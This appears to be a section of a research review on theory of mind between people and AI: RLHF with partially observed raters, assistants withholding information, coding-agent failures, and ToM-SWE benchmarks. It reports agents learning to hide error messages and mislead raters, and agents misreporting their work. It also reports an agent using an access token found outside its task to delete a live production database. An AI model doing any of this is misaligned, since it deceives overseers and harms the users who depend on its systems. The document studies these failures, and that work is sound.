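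The agent's theory of mind had no significant effect on the team's score. But people felt they understood the agent better when it had theory of mind, and that it understood them better. Teams in which both players could send messages scored lower, and most participants thought messages added to their burden.

*When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) discusses this kind of loss from two-way messaging and suggests that pretending an AI has theory of mind might hinder collaboration. The cooking results don't support this, because the lower scores came with the messages, not the theory of mind. But the paper is right to recommend more broadly that researchers measure how an agent changes people's behaviour and results during real work, instead of only checking whether it passes a false-belief test.

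People can easily feel understood by an agent without performing better. A person feels understood when the agent's behaviour makes sense to her. Her results improve only if she learns something new, can act on it, and gains more from doing so than she loses by paying attention to it. In the burger kitchen and the fetcher game, people could watch their partner move, so they often learned little new from a message or display. In the kitchen, they also had to deal with messages while cooking.

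GOMA's messages helped people finish faster, but those messages were about objects the people hadn't found. The card learner's beliefs were also hidden, and its teachers could take their time over each remark. Amitai and colleagues cite two earlier experiments, one with a robot and one with an AI agent, in which announcing the machine's intentions raised trust without significantly improving performance. They also cite a study in which people felt interrupted when a robot asked about their intentions, though their measured performance did not suffer.

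### People who are better at modelling the AI

People who are good at working out what an AI knows may benefit more from using it, even if the AI has no model of them. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, looked for this skill in existing data from 667 people. The participants answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024. There were 396 questions in all.

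People working alone answered 55.5% of the questions correctly. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised this by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. People improved even on questions that the AI could not answer by itself. In a separate dataset, people received fixed advice and couldn't reply. On every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people working alone. This suggests that the back-and-forth helps people judge what the AI knows, though the two datasets also used different tasks.

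The people who did best alone did not always do best with AI. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, but most people had answered only three questions alone, which gives a rough measure of ability. Among those who had answered six, the correlation was 0.64.

Riedl and Weidmann measured how well people modelled the AI by having GPT-4.1 rate participants' messages from 0 to 5 for signs of theory of mind, such as giving the AI background it lacked, asking it to justify an answer or challenging a possible mistake. People with higher ratings did better with AI. Their extra advantage over working alone was 0.65 on the log-odds scale, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 1.26.

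Riedl and Weidmann conclude that this skill helps people when they work with AI but not when they work alone. The conclusion about working alone is less certain, because the estimated advantage was 0.40, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.99, so the data are also compatible with a substantial benefit.

The ratings also counted greetings and thanks as signs of theory of mind. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* cites research showing that people follow social rules with computers out of habit, without believing the machine is human-like, so politeness is poor evidence that someone is modelling the AI. A rating that left out such signs gave a larger estimate of the extra advantage, 1.53, with an interval from 0.48 to 2.57. GPT-4.1's ratings agreed moderately with the averaged judgements of human raters on 120 conversations, although individual human raters barely agreed with one another.

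The same person's ratings varied from question to question, and the AI gave better answers when the ratings were higher than usual for that person. A fixed trait, such as general experience with chatbots, can't explain this variation. But GPT-4.1 rated both the messages and the answers. A clear, complete message may also get a better answer whether or not its writer thought about what the AI knew. Riedl and Weidmann controlled for message length, readability and spelling, and the link remained. They acknowledge they have not shown that modelling the AI causes better results. An experiment could test this by teaching some people to model the AI and comparing their results with those of people who weren't taught.

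They also found no sign that individual people gained unusually much or little from AI at particular levels of difficulty. They interpret this as consistent with a partnership in which people adapt to the AI but it doesn't adapt to them. They suggest that developers train models to respond to what users know and think, rather than to be more accurate on their own.

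## Training on feedback from people who see only part of what the AI did

Someone who misjudges what an AI system knows may waste some time or get a worse answer. The mistake can do more damage when she rates the system's work and its developers train it on her ratings, because the system then learns from what she thinks it did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand that had to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters thought it had grasped the ball and approved, so the training rewarded the wrong behaviour.

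The training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of outputs and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the training program adjusts the AI system so that the reward model scores its outputs highly. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists two of the strong assumptions behind this method. One is that raters recognise good performance, which did not hold in the robot hand example. The other is that the reward model represents their preferences faithfully.

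### What a rater scores

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF teaches an agent when the rater sees only part of each run. Let s be everything that happened in a run, G(s) its true value to the rater, and o what she sees of it, such as a log file. She has to guess the rest, so she holds a belief B(s | o) about which run produced the log. The value she gives the log is an average over her guesses:

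value of log o = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

She compares two logs by these values and makes the usual noisily rational choice between them. Standard RLHF treats her choices as judgements of the runs themselves. With enough comparisons, it learns how good each run looks to her and trains the agent to maximise that.

The rater in this model is careful and knows what she wants. Her ratings go wrong because she can't see everything the agent did, and partly because of what she believes about how it behaves. If the log doesn't mention a step, she has to decide whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. Lang and colleagues show that if she knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, her ratings would be right on average.

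### Hiding an error message

In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers on a computer. It can then stop, try to install CUDA (a software package that needs those drivers) with any errors logged, or try to install CUDA while discarding any error messages. The rater sees only the log.

Installing the drivers is worth 1 to the rater, and installing CUDA is worth another 10. A failed attempt to install CUDA subtracts 5 if the agent logs it and 6 if the agent hides it. When a hidden attempt fails, the log shows only that the drivers were installed, as it would if the agent had never tried to install CUDA.

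Suppose a rater sees this short log and thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped or to have hidden a failure. She values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 6) = −2. A logged failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding a failure therefore raises her score by 2 points, although it lowers the true value by 1 point.

The table shows the average value of each choice in two of the settings that Lang and colleagues tested. "Suspicion" is the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure when she sees the short log.

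| The agent's choice | True value (50% chance of success, 50% suspicion) | How it looks | True value (10% chance of success, 90% suspicion) | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try, with errors logged | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try, with errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the task has a 50% chance of success, the agent should attempt it with errors logged, but RLHF teaches it to hide them. RLHF favors hiding errors unless the rater's suspicion exceeds five sixths (about 83%). Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. The trained agent looks better to the rater than the best possible agent would, and the rater overestimates it by more, in this case by an average of 1.5 points.

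If the installation has a 10% chance of success, the agent should stop. But the suspicious rater would mistake the short log for a hidden failure and undervalue it by 5.4 points. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to attempt the installation anyway, just to show that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification: the agent does less valuable work in order to reduce how much the rater underestimates it. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work in detail and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

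In a second example, the agent is supposed to install NumPy, a Python package, and the rater sees a log that by default records only errors. If the log doesn't mention NumPy, the agent either installed it successfully or never tried. The agent can also write a long log that proves success, but the rater would rather not read it. If the installation has a 50% chance of success, the best choice is to try it with the default log. RLHF doesn't teach this, however likely the rater thinks success is when the log doesn't mention NumPy. If the rater puts that probability above 30%, the agent learns to skip the installation and get credit for it anyway. Below 30%, it learns to write the long log.

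### Why one of the two failures must occur

Suppose the policy that looks best to the raters isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy isn't the one that looks best to them. Lang and colleagues prove that the best-looking policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the optimal one.

A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals the rater's average overestimate minus her average underestimate. The best-looking policy looks better than the optimal one but is worse, so this difference is larger for it. The rater must therefore overestimate it more than the optimal policy, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is overjustification, or both.

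The theorem assumes that the same state always produces the same observation, that the rater is noisily rational given what she believes happened, and that there are unlimited comparisons and a perfectly optimised agent. Her beliefs can be anything. Lang and colleagues consider the rationality assumption optimistic and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. The theorem doesn't establish how often ratings mislead agents, or how much value is lost when they do. It also applies to direct preference optimisation, a common alternative to RLHF that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

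### Interpreting ratings through the rater's beliefs

The theory-of-mind remedy keeps the ratings but changes how the learner interprets them. If the learner knows what a rater would believe after seeing each log, it can look for values that would lead someone with those beliefs to give those ratings. This applies inverse planning to ratings instead of movements. The learner would then treat a low rating for the short log as a judgement on a mix of two things the AI might have done, stopping or hiding a failure.

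Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four settings, two for CUDA and two for NumPy. Standard RLHF didn't find the best policy in any of them. The learner that modelled the rater's beliefs found it in three, but still learned to hide errors in the CUDA setting with 50% suspicion.

It failed there because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was discarding errors, so the ratings depend only on the average value the rater expects from those two outcomes. Both are actually worth 10. But a rater who thinks them equally likely would give the same ratings if success with errors hidden were worth 110 and success with errors logged were worth −90. An agent trained on the second pair of values would hide errors. The other CUDA setting has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the learner's success there to luck. Only the NumPy settings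 have no ambiguity.

In general, two sets of values fit the same ratings if the average difference between them, under the rater's beliefs, is the same for every log she might see. More ratings of the same kind can't show which set is right. An agent trained on some of the sets that fit can be worse than one trained with standard RLHF.

When there is no such ambiguity, small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the inferred values. The harder problem is getting a belief model at all, because beliefs differ from rater to rater and nobody assigns probabilities to every possible history of a computer.

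Lang and Forré therefore describe the rater's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid, simple or insecure. For each feature, they multiply how strongly she thinks it is present by how much she likes it, and her score is the total. In one of their examples, she rates several pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one. If she notices no flaws in the others either, her scores don't show how much she minds flaws, so a reward that favours insecure code fits them perfectly.

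Adding one piece of code in which she notices a flaw solves the problem. Suppose she gives 2 to code when all she sees is that it is valid, and −3 to valid code when she also notices a flaw. A flaw must be worth −5 to her, so the learner can correct her score for the code with the overlooked flaw from 2 to −3.

The correction works only if the learner knows that the flaw exists and that the rater missed it. The learner must therefore already be able to find security flaws, and it needs her ratings only to learn how much she cares about them. This is a strong requirement, though it might be realistic for an AI system that checks code better than its raters do.

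Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of the features the rater perceived in the examples she rated. With four features, four suitably varied examples can be enough. Prior knowledge about her preferences can reduce the number.

They also relax the requirement to know her beliefs exactly. The learner can use a richer belief model that "covers" her real one, meaning it can represent every combination of true values and ratings that the real one could produce. If the richer model leaves no ambiguity, the learner infers the right values without identifying the concepts she actually uses. But a richer model can leave more ambiguity than the real one, so the learner may need ratings of more varied examples.

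Lang and Forré suggest building such a model by adapting a large general-purpose AI model. They point to research on sparse autoencoders, which translate a language model's internal activity into concepts people can interpret. The proposal is plausible but untested, since the paper contains no experiments. Even a model with all the right concepts could misjudge which ones a hurried rater would notice.

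### Tests with human raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this kind of training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and they could run their own tests.

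The raters could see each answer or program in full but had little time to check it. Lang and colleagues analysed a closely related problem, in which part of the run is hidden from the rater.

The table shows how often raters were wrong before and after the models' RLHF training. The last two columns show the share of incorrect outputs that raters accepted. The question-answering task used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site.

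| Task | Raters' errors before | Raters' errors after | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. Raters spent at least as long on the trained models' work, so less effort doesn't explain their errors. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the raters' tests but failed others. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead of human feedback, the models' mistakes misled raters far less often.

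These results are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code and experiments that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. They fixed the problems in one of the three experiments, reran it and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimising for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them.

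The raters in the original study did make more mistakes, but possibly because of faults in how those models were trained, so the percentages are poor evidence of what ordinary RLHF does. One corrected experiment also can't show that ordinary RLHF is safe, especially since Wen and colleagues used models with about 7 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards.

Raters also usually judge advice before they can see how it turns out. *RLHS* (2025) reports that such feedback teaches models to exploit the raters' predictions. It proposes simulating the consequences and collecting the feedback afterwards. Raters then have more information, so the learner has less need to model their mistaken beliefs, but the method depends on the simulation being accurate.

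### A model of a mind can also help to mislead it

All of these remedies require a machine to have more information about what people believe and overlook. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) notes that better theory of mind may help AI systems cooperate with people, but may also help them deceive and manipulate people. In the CUDA example, an agent that detected that the rater's suspicion was below 83% could predict that hiding errors would lead to better feedback.

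An agent can learn to mislead people without a model of their minds. In the standard RLHF experiments, neither the learner nor the agent represented the rater's beliefs, but the agent still learned to hide errors because hidden errors got better ratings. Refusing to build models of raters wouldn't remove this incentive. Such models could still be harmful, though, because an agent that has one could find new ways to mislead people without trial and error.

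Whether a model of the rater's beliefs is dangerous depends on what the agent is trying to maximise. In the remedy, the learner uses this model to infer what the rater values, and the agent then pursues those values instead of her approval. The same model would be dangerous in an agent that was still rewarded for high ratings. The remedy is also only as good as the learner's inference about the rater's values. In the CUDA setting with 50% suspicion, the agent still hid errors even though the learner had a correct model of the rater's beliefs.

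*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) extends assistance games, in which the assistant fully shares the person's goal, to cases where neither player sees everything. In one example, the assistant tries to install CUDA on a remote machine, with a 50% chance of success, and the person then decides whether to run an experiment. Running it is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, her best choice is not to run it, which is worth 0. With a log, she runs it only when the installation worked, which is worth 0.5 on average. The assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log may reveal its own failure.

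But even an assistant that shares her goal may have reasons to hide information from her. Emmons and colleagues say an action interferes with observation if another action would have the same effect on the world but give the person strictly more information. They found three reasons why an assistant might interfere in this way.

The assistant may know something it can't tell the user. Suppose she asks for a list of available CUDA versions. There are six, but only two work with her other software, and only the assistant knows which. If she picks at random from the full list, she has a one in three chance of getting a version that works. If the assistant removes the four that don't work, she is certain to get one that does. Emmons and colleagues prove that an optimal assistant never needs to hide information like this if it can send her unlimited messages without penalty. They add that real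 messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them.

The assistant may also have an incentive to change what she sees so that it can learn her preferences. When choosing between two computers for a job, she might care a lot about whether a machine uses graphics chips or ordinary processors, and only slightly about the processor's brand. If both machines have ordinary processors, her choice reveals only her brand preference. If the assistant has to choose machines for her later, it could learn more by making one of them look like a graphics machine. This is much more troubling than shortening a list, because it shows her something false. The incentive disappears if she can tell the assistant her preferences and it can send her messages too.

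The last reason is that she may choose badly when she has full information. Suppose she must pick one of two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so she expects the right one to be worth 4. With α = 1 in the noisily rational formula, she gets an average of 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary.

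The gain is small and comes from a peculiarity of the formula, in which people are more careless when less is at stake. The calculation doesn't include the manual's length, the intuitive reason to prefer a summary. An assistant with a poor model of human error could therefore withhold information for no good reason.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products. Each product had two qualities. She could see one of them for every product, and the assistant could see the other for two products. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding as many products as it could, in effect choosing for her, even though it knew less than she did. When she chose more carefully, hiding too many products took away information she could have used. If the assistant knew nothing that she didn't, hiding products only made the results worse.

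Emmons and colleagues don't call this behaviour deception. They prove that if the person knows the assistant's policy, she can still form well-calibrated beliefs, meaning that things she considers 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. If she knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions, the short list even gives her more information than the full one. But few people know their assistant's policy, and someone who doesn't could wrongly believe that the short list is complete. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future assistants could show when they are hiding something and let the user override it. For the version list, a note about the missing versions and a button to show them would be enough.

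## Coding agents: how they misread developers, and a test of modelling the user

The agents that hid failed installations existed only in worked examples and simulations. Coding agents in daily use work on real systems, where they edit a developer's files, run commands and connect to outside services, often without anyone checking each step. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, on 24 April 2026 one such agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms.

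### How an agent deleted a live database

Companies like PocketOS usually run two copies of their software. Customers use the production copy, and developers test changes on the staging copy, where mistakes should do no harm. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, it found that some login credentials didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, but that volume held the production database.

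*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the customer's side. To delete the volume, the agent needed an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. The deletion took one command and nine seconds, with no confirmation step. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

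Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent used a token it found on the user's machine and that nobody had told it to delete a database. Abdelwahab also describes Railway's part in the deletion. The company gave people 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume through its website, but deleted the volume at once when a program sent the same command. Railway already knew that this could hurt customers, because another customer had lost a volume on 13 April and an employee had replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

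Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower ones existed but that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Railway still had backups elsewhere, though the deletion had made them look unavailable. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. The 48-hour delay now applies to deletions by programs too.

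Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the database. It replied that it had "guessed" that the deletion "would be scoped to staging only", and listed the rules it had broken. If this is accurate, the agent had a false belief about the world. But the reply is weak evidence of that, because a language model writes such an explanation by continuing the conversation, which by then included the deletion and Crane's question. It could have produced much the same text whether or not it had considered the difference between staging and production beforehand. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises caution about the story for a similar reason.

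The reply is also imprecise about the rules. The rule it quotes at length forbids destructive "git commands", but the command that deleted the volume had nothing to do with git, a tool that tracks versions of code. The rule's purpose still plainly covered the deletion.

We can't tell from the command whether the agent believed the volume belonged only to staging, never considered the question, or recognised the risk and went ahead. Abdelwahab writes that agents often don't distinguish production from staging, or have a wrong idea of the difference, but he has no separate evidence about this agent. It is clearer that Crane was wrong about what the agent could do. "I thought we were protected," he told ABC News. Railway's delay helps in all these cases because it gives people time to undo a deletion.

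In an earlier case, the error came from outside the language model. Fortune (2026) reports that a developer named Grigorev lost a website's live systems, including years of course data, after a set-up mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. He recovered the data with help from his hosting company and concluded that he had relied on the agent too much by letting it make and carry out the changes unchecked. Fortune (2025) reports that after Replit's agent deleted a customer's production data in 2025, the company began separating development and production databases automatically and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent.

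### What developers object to

Incidents like these make the news because they are extreme. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary work, using logs that developers had made public from 20,574 sessions in 1,639 software projects. Some developers used an agent inside a code editor, and others ran one from a command line, where agents tend to work longer between messages.

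The researchers counted an episode whenever a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. GPT-5.4 listed the episodes in each session, then checked each one against quotations from the log. This check removed 46% of them. In many of those removed, GPT-5.4 had flagged something the developer accepted, applying its own standard instead of the developer's. In others, it had attributed a fault to the agent that the log didn't show. Human experts examined 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and accepted 93% of that sample.

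GPT-5.4 also labelled what went wrong in each episode. The percentages add up to more than 100 because an episode can have several labels.

| What went wrong | All episodes | In code editors | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| It misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
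| It wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| It misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| It did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| It got a command or tool wrong | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

Misreading what the developer wanted is a goal mismatch. In one episode, a developer asked, "could we paginate?" The agent made the page load more items as the user scrolled, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page. In 44% of such episodes, the instruction left out something important and the agent filled the gap with a plausible guess. Doing more than the developer asked often has the same cause. When a developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, the agent took the question as a complaint and changed the format, although the developer wanted landscape.

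An agent that misdiagnoses a project is wrong about the world. One developer pasted in error messages that named several files. The agent replied that those files didn't exist and blamed outdated settings, but the next attempt produced errors from the same files. The most common cause of such misdiagnoses, at 41%, was acting before gathering enough information.

When an agent misreports its work, it gives the developer a false belief. In one case, a developer asked for a complete check that a feature worked, and the agent answered that all ten parts were finished. The developer then tried the feature and got a database error. The count includes only the misreports that developers discovered and objected to in the log, so the true number must be higher.

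The same limitation hides other differences. If a developer is wrong about the project and the agent follows her instructions, neither has a reason to object. Tang and colleagues have no category for developers' false beliefs, although some of the vague instructions may have come from people who overestimated what the agent knew.

### Constraints that agents knew about and broke

Episodes in which an agent broke a developer's constraint don't fit easily among the four differences. Developers told agents not to keep asking for confirmation, to reuse an existing list of tasks, or to change only one column of a database, and the agents did otherwise. GPT-5.4 attributed 74% of these episodes, or about 28% of all episodes, to the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received. Inferring what a developer wants doesn't help when the developer has already written it down. The agent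 has to follow the instruction, or something outside the agent has to block the forbidden action.

These figures make the division look cleaner than it is. GPT-5.4's labels for causes matched the experts' only 72% of the time, and failure to follow instructions was a catch-all category for cases the other causes didn't explain. In the researchers' example, an agent repeatedly changed a login system's settings in ways that deleted users' accounts or risked deleting them. The researchers count this as a broken constraint, but write that the agent should have inferred the constraint once the developer had lost data, so a better model of the developer's goals might have helped.

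Another 5% of the broken constraints came from agents putting their own defaults first. Some of these agents had their facts wrong, such as one whose outdated knowledge led it to refuse to use an existing AI model.

### What the mistakes cost

In 90.5% of episodes, developers lost only effort or trust. In 8.4%, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse, and in eleven episodes (0.07%) it did damage that was hard to reverse. Eleven in 20,574 sessions is about one in 1,900, so a team that ran 20 sessions a day would expect one after about 94 working days. This estimate is rough because GPT-5.4 agreed with the experts about severity only 64% of the time. When Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, they reported only that the share of hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2%, which would allow for far more than eleven cases in the full set.

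The logs record how an episode ended in only 9.3% of cases. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3% it corrected itself. Tang and colleagues conclude that safety currently depends on developers' attention, which will be harder to sustain as agents work alone for longer. The conclusion is plausible, but the 3% is a poor measure of how often agents catch their own mistakes. The method finds episodes through developers' objections, so it misses most mistakes an agent fixes before anyone notices.

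Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less and less often per message. Some of this decline may come from the growing share of command-line sessions, which have fewer objections per message than code editor sessions (0.051 compared with 0.132). Broken constraints and misreported work grew as a share of objections, while misdiagnoses, faulty code and unrequested work shrank. The rise in broken constraints appears in both settings. The rise in misreported work is less certain because it isn't statistically significant in either setting alone.

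Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards code that passes tests and reports that make the work sound finished, while it is harder to measure whether an agent follows a developer's constraints and reports honestly. That would fit the analysis of RLHF, in which agents learn whatever looks good to the rater, but the logs can't show how the models came to behave this way.

Trouble also tends to continue from one session to the next. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same project also had an episode 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without any. Difficult projects or developers who complain readily would produce this pattern, but so would agents that forget what a developer told them the day before.

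### ToM-SWE: a second agent that models the developer

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found five agents that keep no memory of their own between sessions and five that do. Some of those without memory load instructions from a file written by the developer, but never add to it. One of these is OpenHands, which many developers use for everyday work.

*ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a memory to OpenHands through a second agent, which models the developer while the first writes the code. Suppose a developer asks for a program that collects data from web pages but doesn't say which of two common libraries they prefer. The coding agent can ask the second agent, which may find the preference in an earlier session.

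The second agent's memory has three tiers:

- The first holds complete records of earlier sessions.
- The second holds an analysis of each session, covering what the developer wanted, how they felt and which preferences they showed.
- The third holds one overall profile, which combines the analyses into a summary of the developer's coding preferences and style of communication.

When the coding agent consults it, the second agent receives a question and the session so far. It already has the overall profile and can search the other two tiers, by default in up to three steps. It then returns suggestions with a confidence score. After the session, it analyses the new record and updates the profile.

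The coding agent decides when to ask for advice, which saves time and money. But an agent that is sure of a wrong interpretation has no reason to ask, just as the agent that assumed full knowledge in the two-cupboard example had little reason to ask which drink the person wanted.

### Two benchmarks with simulated developers

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from software projects, each with tests to check solutions. An existing variant, Ambiguous SWE-bench, makes the problem descriptions vague and lets the agent question a simulated user who knows the details. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the coding model, the ordinary OpenHands agent solved 51.9% of the problems, and the agent with a partner solved 63.4%.

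The researchers built the other benchmark, Stateful SWE-bench, to include a history with each user. They made 15 profiles of developers' communication styles and preferences from 453 real sessions, used with the developers' consent. One developer might want every question before the work starts, answer in fewer than 15 words and ignore all but the first question, while another is happy to discuss details throughout. Each profile came with 20 earlier sessions, whose messages GPT-5 had edited to fit the profile. GPT-5 also played the developer.

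Here the ordinary agent solved 18.1% of the problems and the agent with a partner solved 59.7%, according to the paper's abstract and results. The introduction gives 13.5% and 57.4% instead, with no explanation for the difference. The gain is about 42 points by the first pair of figures and 44 by the second, so the discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion.

On a scale of 1 to 5, the simulated developers also rated the ordinary agent 2.57 on average and the agent with a partner 3.62. In 21.5% of cases, they were highly satisfied with the partnered agent even though it had failed to solve the problem, compared with 8.8% for the ordinary agent. Zhou and colleagues examined 44 of these cases and concluded that the simulated developers had given high ratings for careful investigation and clear communication, and that the agent hadn't misled anyone about the outcome. Even so, a company that judged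 its agents by satisfaction alone would overestimate how much work they finish.

### Whether memory alone explains the gain

The ordinary agent made no use of the earlier sessions, so the partnered agent may have done better simply because it had more information. Zhou and colleagues tested this with an agent that searched the earlier sessions itself. It did worse than the partnered agent with all three coding models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, searching even lowered the share of solved problems from 18.7% to 14.4%. In a preliminary test on 100 problems, a single agent that handled both the coding and the user model solved 27.17%. (No whole number of problems out of 100 gives this figure, so some runs probably didn't count.)

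Raw records are therefore not enough, and having a separate agent turn them into advice seems to help. But the experiments don't show that the advice has to be about the user. The partner still added 11.5 points on Ambiguous SWE-bench, which has no earlier sessions. It may have inferred what the vague description meant, or a second opinion may be useful whatever it concerns. Testing a partner that gave only technical advice, with no model of the user, would have helped separate these explanations.

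On 100 problems from Stateful SWE-bench, the coding agent solved 38% with the small model GPT-5 nano as its partner, at an extra cost of about two cents per session. Using Claude Sonnet 4 as the partner added 17 cents to a typical cost of $1.08. The GPT-5 nano result suggests that the gain doesn't come simply from a strong partner solving the problems itself, since such a small model should then have helped much less.

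The way the simulated developers communicate is a likelier explanation than their preferences for why the number of solved problems more than tripled. The tests check whether the code works, and many of the preferences concern matters that don't affect this, such as branch names or comment style. The simulated developers know the full problem, but some answer only one question, or none once the work has begun. An agent that knows this can ask its most important question first. The ordinary agent solved 51.9% of the problems with Ambiguous SWE-bench's more forthcoming user, so losing access to information would explain much of its fall to 18.1%. If so, the partner's model of the user was useful mainly for working out how to get answers.

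### How far simulated users resemble real ones

That explanation makes it important that the simulated developers are realistic. Zhou and colleagues compared 30 of the simulated developers' satisfaction ratings with human judgements and found a correlation of 0.86. This supports the ratings, but it doesn't show that real developers would have behaved the same way during the work.

A later study with the same lead author, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), gives reason for doubt. It had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop, and compared them with 31 language models in the same roles. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people, but more with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%. The simulated customers were politer, gave more information at once and seldom lost patience. The researchers warn that these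 findings may not extend to coding. The terse profiles in Stateful SWE-bench also avoid some of this excessive helpfulness, though they replace it with fixed rules that an agent can learn more easily than a real person's habits.

The choice of simulator can matter as well. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the same agent completed 67% of shop tasks when one model played the customer and 76% when another did. Simulated customers made the hardest tasks look harder than they were with human customers, and moderately hard ones look easier. The gap between simulated and human results was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English.

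Basing each simulated developer on a recorded session can make it more realistic. Resending the recorded messages wouldn't work, because the developer may have complained about a mistake that a new agent doesn't make. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) therefore uses language models to extract what the developer wanted, what would satisfy them and what led them to raise each request. The simulated developer then objects to an early change, for example, only if the new agent makes one.

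Across 89 sessions, the replies of Kim and colleagues' simulated developer scored 53 out of 100 for similarity to the real developer's, slightly above the 51 of a simulator that followed a script of the recorded messages. In another test, one agent was told to repeat the actions that the real developer had objected to, and another was told to avoid them. The agent told to avoid them won 66% of the comparisons, which were based on both the work done and the number of messages needed. With the scripted simulator, which distinguished the two agents less well, it won 56%. But in 52% of replays, Kim and colleagues' simulated developer asked for extra work that the real one had never requested.

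### Personal guidance from real histories

The histories in Stateful SWE-bench were easier to learn from than real ones, because GPT-5 had made each developer's messages fit a profile. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (Huang, Du and Lan, 2026) used unedited histories of 206 sessions from 13 developers. A language model wrote a page of guidance from about 80% of each developer's sessions, and an agent used it on the rest. A simulated developer stood in for the real one, and another model scored the work out of 100.

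| Guidance for the agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 65.27 |
| From the same developer's sessions | 67.64 |
| From another developer's sessions | 67.75 |
| From all the developers' sessions together | 68.38 |

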